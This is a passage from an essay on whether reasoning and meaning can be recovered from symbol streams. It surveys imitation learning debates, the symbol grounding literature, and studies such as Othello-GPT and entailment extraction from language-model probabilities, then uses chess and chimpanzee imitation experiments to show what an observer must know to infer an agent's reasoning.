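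The arithmetic of R1-Zero's training supports Patel here. On a problem the model solves 15.6 per cent of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success about 93 per cent of the time. A network with random parameters would almost never produce a success to reinforce. Evolution got past this obstacle without human data, but it had an enormous number of attempts and a graded series of easier problems, beginning with ones a worm could solve.

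AlphaGo and AlphaZero fit both views. Sutton can point out that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was better, while Patel can reply that AlphaGo, which learned from them, was already superhuman. Sutton says that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, though he does not claim that it must. His explanation, which he admits is speculative, is that researchers become attached to it. He also treats mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the empirical world, so he is not much troubled by the success of reasoning models at it.

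Patel grants that Sutton has identified some real gaps. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, even though the attempt may be tens of thousands of words long. Animals clearly learn more than that from each encounter with the world. Language models also stop learning from their work after training, except within the text they are currently reading.

### From "such a mind is possible" to "imitation can produce it"

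Byrnes agrees with Sutton about brains and with Patel about the usefulness of human text. His *Foom & Doom 2* argues that all competent human behaviour comes ultimately from reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models get about 99 per cent of their competence from imitation. When a person watches somebody else act, the brain predicts sights and sounds, not muscle commands. A person who then copies the action does so because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if somebody you admire takes it up, and less likely if somebody you despise does. Training a language model involves no such choice, because the model learns to write whatever it learns to predict.

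To explain the 99 per cent, Byrnes guesses how likely a model is to get a difficult proof right at each stage of training.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | $10^{-50}$ |
| After learning from text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After rewards for verified answers | 30% |

Learning from text doubles the chance of success about 156 times, and everything after it adds about 8 more doublings. By this measure, imitation accounts for 95 per cent of the improvement rather than 99, but Byrnes offers the figures only as an illustration. The share also depends on the choice of measure. Someone who wants proofs would care more about the last 8 doublings, which raise the chance from 0.1 to 30 per cent, than about the 156 before them.

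Although Byrnes credits imitation with so much, he argues that the existence of people who keep working things out over months and years doesn't show that a system could learn to do the same by imitating them. The process that produced human thinking was not imitation, so its success is evidence for processes of its own kind.

Byrnes gives a chess version of his example about copying a program as it learns a video game. A network can easily learn to play about as well as a finished AlphaZero by training on its moves. But Byrnes is confident that a network trained only on records of AlphaZero improving from beginner to grandmaster, a rating of about 2500, could not continue the process and reach 3500, far above any human player.

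One critic replied that a language model could teach itself Go by writing out board positions with estimates of their value, looking a few moves ahead in text, correcting the estimates and training on the corrections. Byrnes mostly agreed, but such a system updates its parameters from its own play, so it no longer learns only by imitation. Another critic argued that a sufficiently good imitation of a learner must also learn, and predicted that future imitators would pass the chess test if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero had.

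Some small-scale evidence supports the critics. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Laskin and colleagues in which a system that only imitated recorded data learned a procedure for improving its own performance at new tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' own learner also went beyond its recordings by experimenting, though it needed only a handful of actions. Byrnes accepts that imitation can capture how people figure things out over seconds, but he doubts that it can do so over weeks and months, which is far longer than any of these experiments ran.

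## The objection that symbols need meaning first

Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much reasoning a learner can pick up from a record, but they all assume that the learner can understand at least some of the record. The argument from meaning challenges this assumption for records that contain only signs.

1. Reasoning consists of steps that follow from one another because of what they mean.
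2. An observed symbol stream carries only form, which is to say the shapes of the signs and the order they come in.
3. So an observer cannot identify the steps of the reasoning without first interpreting the symbols.

"It is raining, so the washing will get wet" is a step of reasoning, but to someone who knows no English it could just as well be two unrelated remarks.

The premise about meaning is false for some reasoning. If all A are B, and x is an A, then x is a B, whatever A and B stand for, and a computer can check such a step by comparing the shapes of the symbols. But whoever writes the checking program has to know which signs mean "all" and "is". Also, most everyday reasoning is more like the washing example, where the step depends on what rain does.

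### A room, a dictionary and a telegraph cable

The best-known thought experiment on this subject comes from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand back in response to which others. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story, background information and questions about the story, and the shapes he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. If the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and one question is whether the man ate it, Searle answers correctly without knowing that the story involves a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

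Searle's argument differs slightly from the objection above, because he asks what understanding requires, not what an observer can work out. He says his point is not that different processes can share inputs and outputs. He also has the program, so he has far more to work with than an observer of the symbol stream would. He could list every operation that leads from a question to its answer. If reasoning is a sequence of intermediate states and operations, then he knows the room's reasoning completely and still doesn't know what it is about. The room therefore supports the claim that form is not understanding, but it counts against the claim that nobody can identify steps without interpreting them. Searle could answer that his list would contain only shuffling, since he couldn't identify any operation as the inference that the hamburger went uneaten.

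The strongest reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. But this assumes that he must understand whatever a process inside him understands. Somebody who memorised a chess program as rules for shuffling numbers could beat a grandmaster without knowing she was playing chess. Searle objects that the only reason to credit such a process with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. Neither argument settles whether the system understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) instead treats the room as posing the task of explaining how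 a system could understand Chinese when the part that moves the symbols does not.

Searle also denies that a robot body would help. A camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he would match them by shape like the rest.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad disagrees about sensors. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on somebody interpreting them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where looking up a sign leads only to more signs. Harnad considers this difficult but perhaps possible if Chinese is the learner's second language. Cryptologists manage something like it with dead languages, because they already have a language, know the world and can guess what people were likely to write about. He thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way,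 and that the entire literature of China, computer programs included, would be no more use than the dictionary.

Harnad's solution is to connect a few signs to the senses. A learner who can pick out horses and stripes by sight, and has a name for each, can recognise a zebra on first meeting one if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. He suggests that neural networks could learn to pick out such things. Later work in the same tradition examines how many words need to be connected to the senses. In a dictionary that defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", a reader who knows "not" and either adjective can work out the other. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) looks for the smallest set of words from which definitions alone can reach all the rest, and *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) also examines how those words differ from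 the others.

Harnad's argument gives the objection only limited support. A human observer of a symbol stream is in the cryptologist's position, and so faces only the difficult version of the task. The man in Searle's room may be in that position too. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) points out that he knows Chinese is a language and knows what world its signs refer to, although Searle stipulates that he might not even recognise the marks as writing. A more serious weakness is that Harnad gives no real argument for his claim about Chinese literature. A library contains patterns that a dictionary lacks, and one can investigate whether they would help. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad directed his argument only at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, so it does not automatically apply to neural networks.

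Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) apply the argument to such networks in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies accurately, then cuts the cable and answers the other speaker itself. This works for small talk. Then the islander says that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language that the speaker wants to communicate, and they conclude that no system could learn it from text alone.

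The octopus fails to help with the bear in large part because the islanders had talked about so few things. Bender and Koller put the islander's question to GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless replies. Later models learned from far more text, including a good deal of advice about bears, and give much better answers. Bender and Koller could still say that the islander, not the model, connects the advice to a bear.

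A better reply, which they consider themselves, is that people don't order words at random. For example, programmers write tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. They usually expect these assertions to hold, so a reader who sees many of them can learn something about what setting a variable does. Ordinary speakers also tend to say what they believe. Text may therefore carry traces of its meaning even though it consists only of form.

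### Addition in unknown signs

A small example shows how much the form of symbols can determine. Suppose a stream records addition modulo 5, in which numbers wrap round after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. The observer doesn't know this and sees only unfamiliar signs in groups of three. After enough entries, the observer can fill in a table of which sign follows each pair.

| | ▲ | ★ | ◆ | ■ | ● |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
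| ▲ | ■ | ◆ | ▲ | ● | ★ |
| ★ | ◆ | ● | ★ | ▲ | ■ |
| ◆ | ▲ | ★ | ◆ | ■ | ● |
| ■ | ● | ▲ | ■ | ★ | ◆ |
| ● | ★ | ■ | ● | ◆ | ▲ |

Now suppose the observer suspects addition modulo 5 and wants to know which sign is which number. There are 120 ways to pair the five signs with the numbers 0 to 4. The sign ◆ has to be 0, because combining it with any other sign leaves that sign unchanged. Two ▲s make ■, three make ●, and four make ★, so choosing a number for ▲ determines the other three. Since ▲ can be any number from 1 to 4, four of the 120 pairings fit the table.

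| Sign | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ◆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ▲ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ■ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| ● | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| ★ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Seeing more additions won't help, because all four assignments fit the whole addition table. If the stream also records multiplication, only one assignment remains. In the multiplication table, ▲ leaves every sign unchanged, so it must be 1. The observer doesn't have to know beforehand which table is which, because only multiplication has a sign, ◆, that gives ◆ when combined with any sign.

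The observer now knows which role each sign plays in the arithmetic. But the numbers might be hours on a five-hour clock, or the sheep left over when a farmer divides a flock into pens of five. Both would produce the same tables, so the observer couldn't tell which was meant by seeing more sums.

The observer can sometimes follow the reasoning despite this ignorance. Suppose the agent works out ● + ● + ● in the stream, writing first ▲ and then ★. Even while all four assignments are open, the observer can check both steps against the addition table and could spot a wrong one, because the same steps are correct under each assignment. But if the agent then wrote a new sign that meant "buy another pen", the tables would not explain why.

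The example is easier than real cases because the record covers every combination and contains no errors. If the agent sometimes made mistakes, as the notebook's author does, the observer would also have to decide which entries were mistakes.

### Learning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner could work out from assertions like the programmer's. The learner can ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it never finds out what the value is. A reader of real text can't ask such questions, so if this learner fails, the reader presumably fails too.

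Merrill and colleagues do not require the learner to connect expressions to the world. It has to turn each expression $e$ into a representation $\mu(e)$ so that a second program, $\delta$, which cannot ask any questions, can tell whether two expressions are equal:

$$[\![ e \mid \kappa ]\!] = [\![ e' \mid \kappa ]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

The left-hand side means that $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in context $\kappa$, and the right-hand side means that $\delta$ classifies them as equal there. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language's meaning.

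Emulation is always possible if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers meet this condition, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+6. It stops at the first match, "8", and uses that string's place in the list to represent 2+6. It stops at the same place for 5+3, so $\delta$ can identify the two as equal. The learner has sorted the expressions correctly without learning anything about the number eight.

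Variables and pronouns violate the condition, because x or "she" can stand for different things in different places. Merrill and colleagues build a family of small programming languages to show what can go wrong. Each language has a hidden number $M$, which may be infinite. A program contains a visible number $n$ and a function that returns true if $n$ is less than $M$. The learner has to determine for which $n$ this function equals the constant "true".

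Suppose that $M$ is infinite, so the two are always equal. The learner can make only finitely many queries before it settles on its representations. If the largest $n$ it queries is 1,000, it gets the same answers as it would with $M$ = 1,001. But the two languages differ at $n$ = 5,000, so the learner must be wrong about one of them, and therefore no algorithm can emulate the whole family.

The proof is sound, but it supports the objection less than it may seem to. Running the programs and watching the results would not help a learner, because the output at each $n$ gives the same information as the answer to a question about it. The difficulty comes from having finite evidence and no limit on the possibilities, as it did with Moore's machine that jams at the millionth 1. If the learner knows that $M$ is at most a million, it can find $M$ in 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.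 The standard is also severe, since a single wrong answer at an enormous $n$ counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues think that natural language is probably harder than their examples, but do not claim to have proved anything about it.

### Reading entailment from what people write next

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result in a related paper, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They asked whether the probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Entailment is a relation between meanings, and is close to what the objection says an observer needs.

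Their simplest speakers choose at random, with equal probability, among the sentences they believe. For a corpus written by such people, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

or in other words when $x$ followed by $y$ is as common as $x$ followed by itself. Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, and that a third of writers believe each. They can write "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (true if he has one or two) or "John has two cats", or they can stop. Writers who believe in two cats have three options at each point, and the others have two. Only the writers who believe in two cats can write "two cats" twice, and they do so with probability 1/3 × 1/3, which makes 1/27 of all writers. They write "two cats" and then "a cat" just as often, so the test says, correctly, that having two cats entails having one. "A cat" followed by "two cats" also has a probability of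 1/27, or 0.037. But "a cat" twice has a probability of 0.120, because writers who believe in one cat can produce it too. So having a cat does not entail having two.

Nobody writes like this, so Merrill and colleagues move on to speakers who follow principles associated with the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much information a sentence would give a listener against the cost of saying it. The listener absorbs everything the first time, so saying something that the listener could already infer gains nothing. The test becomes

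$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\ \text{stop})} = \frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\ \text{stop})}$$

The left-hand side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. The right-hand side makes the same comparison after $y$. If the two sides are equal, saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as repeating $y$.

Merrill and colleagues presented this as an exact test, but a later paper reports an erratum stating that it can give false positives for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. The test also requires the true probabilities. An observer who estimated them by counting would need about $10^{10}$ sentences to judge pairs of four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train the language model GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, the estimate is $10^{17}$, or ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of text it has never seen, but the test depends on sentences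 written twice in a row, and there is little reason to expect its estimates for those to be accurate. In a toy language with three possible situations, however, a simple statistical model separated entailed pairs from others better than chance and better than counting.

The paper also proves a much more general theorem, which states that any relation between meanings can be recovered from the probabilities of texts, as long as languages that differ in that relation would also differ in the probability of at least one text. The theorem gives no method for finding the relation, and it assumes that speakers turn meanings into text by a fixed rule. The observer needs assumptions about how people turn beliefs into sentences, just as the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem needed assumptions about how people turn wants into actions.

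Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, found out what happens when such an assumption is wrong. They took language models up to Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and calculated the difference between the logarithms of the test's two sides for pairs of ordinary English sentences. A score near zero should have indicated entailment, and a higher score its absence. On all four of their broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally distinguished them better. But entailed pairs scored higher than the rest, the opposite of what the test predicted.

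The pattern had exceptions. Pairs that depended on "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory, while pairs that depended on "all" and "some" followed the reverse of it.

Merrill and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. They searched several kinds of text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. They estimated that people who avoid redundancy would write such a sentence less than once in 20,000. The rate was about 1 in 400 on Wikipedia and about 1 in 50 in one collection of news articles. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetition, as when a restaurant reviewer complains about a lemon in a beer and then insists that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions.

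Repetition for inattentive listeners didn't explain the reversal, because a version of the test designed to cancel out its effect still gave the reversed result. Writers' conclusions may explain it better. A writer who has just given the reasons for a claim can state the claim with little effort, so an entailed sentence may become more likely rather than less. Merrill and colleagues offer this as a first attempt at an explanation, and they acknowledge that the models' errors in estimating probabilities could also be the cause.

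The experiment supports the claim that text carries information about meaning. But the researchers learned whether high or low scores indicated entailment by comparing the scores with labels from people who already understood the sentences. An observer with only the text and the theory would have read the scores backwards and done worse than guessing.

### Recovering a board from moves

The best-known case of a model recovering what its symbols stand for comes from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, then flips the trapped discs. The legal moves depend on the colour of discs all over the board.

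Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from transcripts of 20 million computer-generated Othello games. Each transcript was a list of squares, represented by 60 arbitrary signs, with no indication that the squares formed a grid or that discs existed. After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

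The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. It misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with around a quarter when the probe was trained on an untrained network's activity. They also changed Othello-GPT's activity so that the probe read a disc as flipped. Othello-GPT's predictions mostly changed to moves that would have been legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used the information. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe works if it reads each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because only that distinction affects which moves are legal.

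Later work complicated this finding. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same position, and differently when they don't. This is close to how Moore grouped a machine's states. Othello-GPT did well on this test when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network works out the board with many separate rules that each cover a few squares, rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. If so, a researcher could read the correct board from the network and still be wrong about how the network computed it.

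The researchers also trained the probe on correct boards, which they could supply because they knew the game. An observer with only the transcripts could not have trained it. That observer might still work out the grid from which moves make others possible, but not the board's orientation. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either diagonal, so four labellings of the squares fit the transcripts equally well, as four labellings of the signs did in modulo-5 addition. The observer also couldn't tell from the moves that the game involves discs rather than, say, farmers fencing in one another's fields.

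### Matching two languages without a dictionary

An observer who already understands one language can try to match an unknown language to it. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) did this for individual words in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They started with word embeddings, lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Each language then forms a cloud of points. The researchers looked for a rotation that would line up one cloud with the other, without giving the program any example translations.

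To find the rotation, the researchers trained two programs against each other. One learned to distinguish the rotated English points from the Spanish ones, and the other adjusted the rotation to make them harder to distinguish. Once the two sets of points roughly coincided, the researchers treated the closest pairs of common words as translations and used those pairs to refine the rotation. The Spanish word nearest to an English word was then a correct translation about 82 per cent of the time. For English and Chinese, the figure was about a third.

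The method assumes that the clouds have much the same shape. The clouds must also be irregular, because a square cloud would fit over another in four positions and the program couldn't choose between them. Languages meet these conditions when their speakers write about similar things in similar proportions. In 2018, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić showed how the method fails when languages don't meet them. Its accuracy was close to zero for English paired with Finnish or Estonian, whose words take many more forms. It also collapsed for English and Spanish when the text in one language came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. A more robust method published the same year by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre got about a third of English–Finnish pairs right, so some of these failures came from the search rather than a lack of shared structure.

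Systems that translate whole sentences without example translations build on the same idea. They start from a rough dictionary, translate a sentence into the other language and back, and adjust until the result matches the original. This also assumes that the two languages can express roughly the same things.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues have since aligned different neural networks' embeddings of entire texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), they converted one network's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. On a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, the converted embeddings scored up to 0.92 against the second network's own embeddings of the same texts. But both networks had learned from human text, and an agent whose symbols concerned some unfamiliar activity might have an embedding space with no counterpart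 to match it to.

When alignment does work, the observer learns more than the roles that the modulo-5 tables gave. If an unknown sign is matched to "sheep", an English speaker knows what the sign stands for because they already know what "sheep" means. This is how Harnad's cryptologists succeed. A program that matched two languages without understanding either would have a good dictionary but wouldn't know what any word in it stands for.

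### How much of the objection survives

A symbol stream does carry only form, but the conclusion follows only if form also contains no information about how meanings are related. The evidence considerably weakens that unstated assumption. An observer can recover an arithmetic table from bare signs, the probabilities of sentences contain information about entailment, and a network can infer the state of a board from a list of moves. In such cases an observer may be able to follow, and even correct, an agent's steps without knowing what the agent is talking about.

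The objection is still right that form does not determine what signs stand for, and some steps of reasoning depend on what they stand for. Somebody who knows how the word for rain relates to every other word in the stream still can't check whether the washing will get wet, except by trusting what other people have written about washing. They couldn't tell from the stream if all of those people were wrong.

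Even to recover relations, the observers relied on a record without slips, a theory of how people choose their words, labels from English speakers, correct boards, or a language they already understood. Quine, Davidson and Lewis each developed a theory of interpretation about which assumptions of this kind an interpreter is entitled to make.

Knowing how sentences are related is also not enough to recover the agent's own reasoning. An observer might correctly see that five sentences of complaints about the oysters in a restaurant review entail a sixth, that the oysters were disappointing. But the reviewer may have reached that verdict by adding up the complaints, or may have disliked the first oyster and found the reasons afterwards.

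## What an observer must know before inferring reasoning

A chess move can show how much an observer must know before inferring a player's reasoning. White's knight stands between her queen and a black bishop. She captures a pawn with the knight, and the bishop can now take her queen, her most powerful piece.

A chess player who leaves her queen where a bishop can take it may be offering it as bait, or she may not have seen that the bishop could take it. In an old opening trap called Légal's mate, if Black takes the queen, White can give checkmate two moves later. A commentator might also call the move a blunder, meaning a mistake that badly worsens a player's position. "Blunder" judges the move, while "bait" and "did not see it" are claims about her thinking, so a move can be both bait and a blunder. If she sets this trap when Black has a knight on f6, the knight can capture the piece that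 was supposed to give checkmate, and she has lost her queen for very little.

### Which differences between signals count

Suppose the observer has a film of a chess game but has never heard of chess. The players move pieces, straighten them, press clocks and scratch their ears. White's knight may turn from left to right during a move and land slightly off centre, but only the square it lands on matters. An observer who counts every angle of the knight as a different move will hardly ever see the same move twice, and so won't learn what usually follows it. But if the observer ignores a bishop's colour, they can't tell whether it is attacking or defending a queen.

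With enough film, the observer could learn much about which differences matter from the players' reactions. For example, neither player changes their play because of the way a knight is facing. But some differences matter only rarely. In tournament chess, a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if a legal move exists, unless she has first announced that she is only adjusting it. White may have touched the knight, noticed the bishop too late and had to move the knight anyway. An observer who thinks the touch is irrelevant will mistake this forced move for a choice.

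### What the signs refer to

In a written chess record, Nxe5 means that a knight captures something on the square e5. An observer who can tell the characters apart but doesn't know what they refer to sees only a stream of symbols. The observer could still learn which entries tend to follow which, as Othello-GPT did with Othello moves. That may be nearly enough to understand the game itself, because a chess queen is defined entirely by how it moves.

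To understand what chess players say about a game, an observer must know what their words refer to. If White cries "My queen!" when a bishop takes it, that is evidence that she had not seen the danger, but only to an observer who knows which piece she means. If she groans before Black has decided whether to take the queen, she may be faking dismay to lure Black into taking it.

### What the actions do

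The observer must know how bishops move and capture to see that the queen is in danger, and must also know about checkmate to see that White may be setting a trap. An observer who understood captures but not checkmate would think that every player who gave up a queen had made a mistake.

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested what learners do when they cannot see what an action achieves. A young chimpanzee watched a person use a stick to get food out of a box. The person first removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked the stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier and achieved nothing. The person then opened a door at the front and pulled out the food with the stick. There were two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other was transparent, which let the chimpanzee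 see the barrier stop the stick.

Twelve chimpanzees took part, six starting with each box. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sixteen children aged three and four, using a sticker as the prize. The table shows the median share of each group's pokes that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
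| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless pokes, then mostly dropped them once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly left the pokes out, even when they moved to the opaque box, presumably because they remembered what they had seen. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, and avoided food behind a clear barrier. They therefore seem to have known enough to recognise that a poke was useless when they could see inside the box.

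The groups were small, and chimpanzees readily poke sticks into holes without a demonstration, so the ones tested may have copied where to poke rather than how. But they also tended to open the door the way they had seen the person do it, by lifting or sliding, which suggests they copied some of the method too.

The children copied the useless actions whether or not they could see inside the box, even though the experimenter left the room while they tried it. Psychologists call this overimitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, later studies confirmed it in children and adults and across cultures, but found no evidence of it in other primates. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* reports that it increases with age.

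One possible explanation is that the children didn't realise the actions were useless. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* points out that a transparent box may not make this obvious to every observer. But in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the children who copied an unnecessary action rated it as more irrational than those who left it out, so confusion about causes is unlikely to be the full explanation. Horner and Whiten suggest that children pay more attention to what people do and assume they do it on purpose. In a pilot study, children told them they thought the game was about copying. A wish to please the demonstrator can't fully explain the copying either, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in people who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the demonstrator.

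A chimpanzee with an opaque box and a child with a clear one may perform the same useless action for different reasons. The child may reasonably think that an adult who repeats an odd action three times has a reason for it. Someone learning chess might likewise copy a master's strange-looking knight move, trusting that it is good.

An observer must also know what else the agent could have done. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched a woman switch on a light with her forehead. The infants used their foreheads too when her hands had been free, but used their hands when she had been holding a blanket around herself, as if they understood that she had used her head only because her hands were busy. Similarly, if the knight move was White's only legal move, an observer can learn nothing about her plans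 from it.

### What counts as success or error

Whether leaving the queen is an error depends on what White is trying to do. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, giving away a queen may be an excellent move. A grandmother playing her granddaughter may leave her queen so that the child can win. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, an observer can't rule out from the moves alone that White wants to lose.

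An observer who knows that both chess players want to win can define error exactly in some positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studies positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play by both sides. A blunder is a move that makes this result worse for the player, for instance by turning a win into a draw. The study leaves out positions in which the player is already lost, because no move can make the result worse.

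This definition identifies a blunder without explaining why the player made it. It also assumes a perfect opponent. A player who is already losing can offer her queen in a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid. By this definition she has given up nothing, though the trap may be her best chance against a real opponent.

### How competent and consistent the agent is

An observer who knows the rules, the position and White's aim may still be unsure whether she set a trap. Suppose that Black has no knight on f6, so the trap works. Suppose also, with made-up probabilities, that White would move her knight 90 per cent of the time if she had seen the trap, 1 per cent if she had seen only that the bishop could take her queen, and 30 per cent if she had seen neither.

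The observer also needs an estimate of how likely each case was before the move. For a beginner, it might be 5 per cent for the trap, 45 per cent for the capture alone and 50 per cent for neither. After the move, the chance that the beginner saw the trap is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.23$$

The same calculation with different starting estimates gives very different results.

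| White is | Saw the trap, before and after the move | Saw neither, before and after the move |
|---|---|---|
| a beginner | 5% → 23% | 50% → 75% |
| a master with plenty of time | 95% → 99.6% | 1% → 0.3% |
| a master with seconds left | 60% → 90% | 20% → 10% |

The observer should therefore conclude that the beginner probably missed the danger and the master probably set a trap, even though they made the same move in the same position. The observer can't estimate White's skill from her mistakes without already knowing which moves were mistakes, but can estimate it independently from her results against other players.

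Many models of human choice treat a bad decision as a good one with random noise added. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead assume that the agent searches for a good option but stops early, and they infer how long it searched. Suppose someone in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue one when the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignores the difficulty of the search might think the person's preferences had changed.

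The method almost perfectly recovered how far ahead five artificial agents searched, but the researchers had built those agents to search exactly as the method assumes. When they applied it to human chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as one would expect if it measured something real. But the model predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.6 per cent for a model with a fixed amount of search and 42.1 per cent for one with no search. These small differences are weak evidence that people search the way the model does.

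The clock matters because players make more mistakes when short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks to predict human moves, but gave only one of them the clock readings. Players with less than 5 per cent of their time left blundered in 11.6 per cent of positions. In the same positions, the network with clock readings blundered 11.4 per cent of the time, and the other 9.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the first network false readings showing plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

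The clock therefore carries information about mistakes that the network could not get from the board. But Dziwniel and Lu changed the network's input, not the players' clocks, and measured how well the network matched human behaviour. Even if a network blunders as often as people do, that doesn't show whether a particular player overlooked a bishop or miscalculated a trap.

Matching how often players blunder also requires considering unlikely moves. *Otter* (2026) describes a chess model that underpredicts blunders because it tries to predict the most common move, and most players don't blunder in most positions. Dziwniel and Lu avoided this by sampling moves according to their predicted probabilities. An observer who always expects the typical move will have trouble explaining an unusual one.

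Varying the task shows how consistent an agent is. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, discuss experiments in which an animal must push food out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. The few capuchin monkeys that solved the task needed a lot of trial and error and kept making mistakes, which suggests that they never understood the trap. Some chimpanzees chose the right end of the tube almost immediately, even when the arrangement changed, although researchers disagree about whether this shows understanding. An observer who could set up chess positions might similarly add the black knight on f6. A player who understood Légal's mate would keep her own knight where it was, while one who had only memorised the moves might lose her queen.

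### Where interpretation could start

The observer so far has had English-speaking informants or at least a rulebook. Several philosophers have asked how interpretation could begin without such help.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist can try the word on other occasions and see whether the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a stage in a rabbit's life, so the speaker would agree on the same occasions if the word meant either of those. The linguist might point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. That question requires a translation of "the same as", and Quine argues that a different translation of that phrase can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

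Quine assumes that the linguist can recognise agreement and disagreement, and can tell what the speaker is seeing and hearing. He concludes that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence doesn't settle theories in physics either, but nobody infers that there are no physical facts. If Chomsky is right, the speaker may mean something definite that behaviour doesn't reveal, and evidence about how people learn words might help identify it.

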